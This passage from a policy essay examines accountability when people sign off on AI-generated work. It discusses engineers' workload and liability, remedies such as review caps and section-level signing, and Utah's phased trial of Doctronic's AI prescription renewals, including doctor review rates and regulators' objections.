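This reply is strong against a chief executive or an audit partner, who can usually change the workload. It is much weaker against a junior engineer. Florida's board disciplines so few engineers that annoying a manager is a more immediate risk than a penalty. If 2% of drafts are faulty, refusing to sign one will look unnecessary 49 times out of 50, and often a colleague will sign it instead. American law protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud, but a complaint that 45 minutes is too short probably doesn't qualify.

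When an engineer's workload left too little time for a proper review, an investigator can judge the engineer's statement and the missed error separately. An engineer who wrote "I checked the method" without doing so made a false statement, whatever the workload. The firm should answer for a review system that was bound to miss errors. Useful evidence includes any message in which the engineer asked for more time, the reply, and what happened to the last person who refused to sign off.

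### Giving signers time, or less to sign for

One remedy is to make the firm responsible for providing time and training. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't specify how much time they need. The American limit of 100 smear slides a day is cruder but much easier to enforce, because an inspector can count slides. Like the reading-time check, such limits can ensure that reviewers have enough time, but not that they pay attention.

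A right to refuse without penalty is less burdensome, and it helps in cases that no rule anticipated. But an employer can punish a refusal quietly, by giving the next good project to someone else. A cap on review hours, like the one Naito proposes, would avoid the confrontation, because unreviewed drafts would wait once the hours ran out, without any junior having to object. The firm should also be suspicious of any team that never refuses anything.

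Signing only for named parts is the most practical remedy when the document is long. American audit rules already let a lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm, such as one that audited a foreign subsidiary, but the report must disclose the division and the size of the other firm's share. A 900-page AI report could carry a list that names a signer for the whole report and, for each section, either names a signer or marks it as unreviewed. An investigator could then see whether anyone was responsible for a page that was wrong. Each signer may take the smallest part they can, so the client has to read the list before accepting the work.

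None of these remedies makes sense if human review adds nothing. An operator could then release the AI's work without a human signature and accept liability for mistakes. Injured people could sue the company, which would probably have more money than an individual signer, and nobody would falsely claim to have reviewed the work. But compensation comes after the harm, and injured people would recover little if the company were uninsured and went bankrupt.

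### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing something close to this. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Utah waived the rules that would have prevented this, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

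The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug or change a dose, and controlled substances are excluded. It verifies the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. It refers complicated cases to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title, sets out three phases:

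| Phase | Renewals | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later ones | 5–10% each month |

The state later made the first phase stricter. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the state's approval before it can move to the second phase.

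Sampling in the third phase would be a weak safeguard against rare mistakes. If 1,000 renewals go out in a month and two are dangerous, a random 10% sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the trial was still in its first phase after seven months, so doctors were reviewing every renewal. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers were the company's own doctors, but their disagreement with the other 9% suggests that they weren't approving everything.

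A second figure, 97%, is less impressive than it sounds. It is the share of cases in which either the first doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate. The second doctor saw only cases in which the first had asked for more information, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which regulates the state's doctors, asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. It wrote that every refill requires clinical judgment, and that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That answered the immediate concern but not the objection to the later phases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic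 AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the trial, reported no serious safety incidents, although an outside test had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system.

Refills in the trial still carry a doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a licensed physician approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. Once the AI sends refills directly to pharmacies, the named doctor may never have seen the case. The company must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and identify AI renewals to the pharmacist, so using the doctor's name is less misleading than it sounds.

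It is less clear who is responsible. The office says that an accountable practitioner is behind every order and that the licensing standards for these doctors have not changed. But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor whose only role was to be the named prescriber. The company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue. So a doctor who never saw the case might escape discipline by the licensing division but still be sued. It would be more accurate to name the company as the prescriber and the doctor as the author of the protocol.
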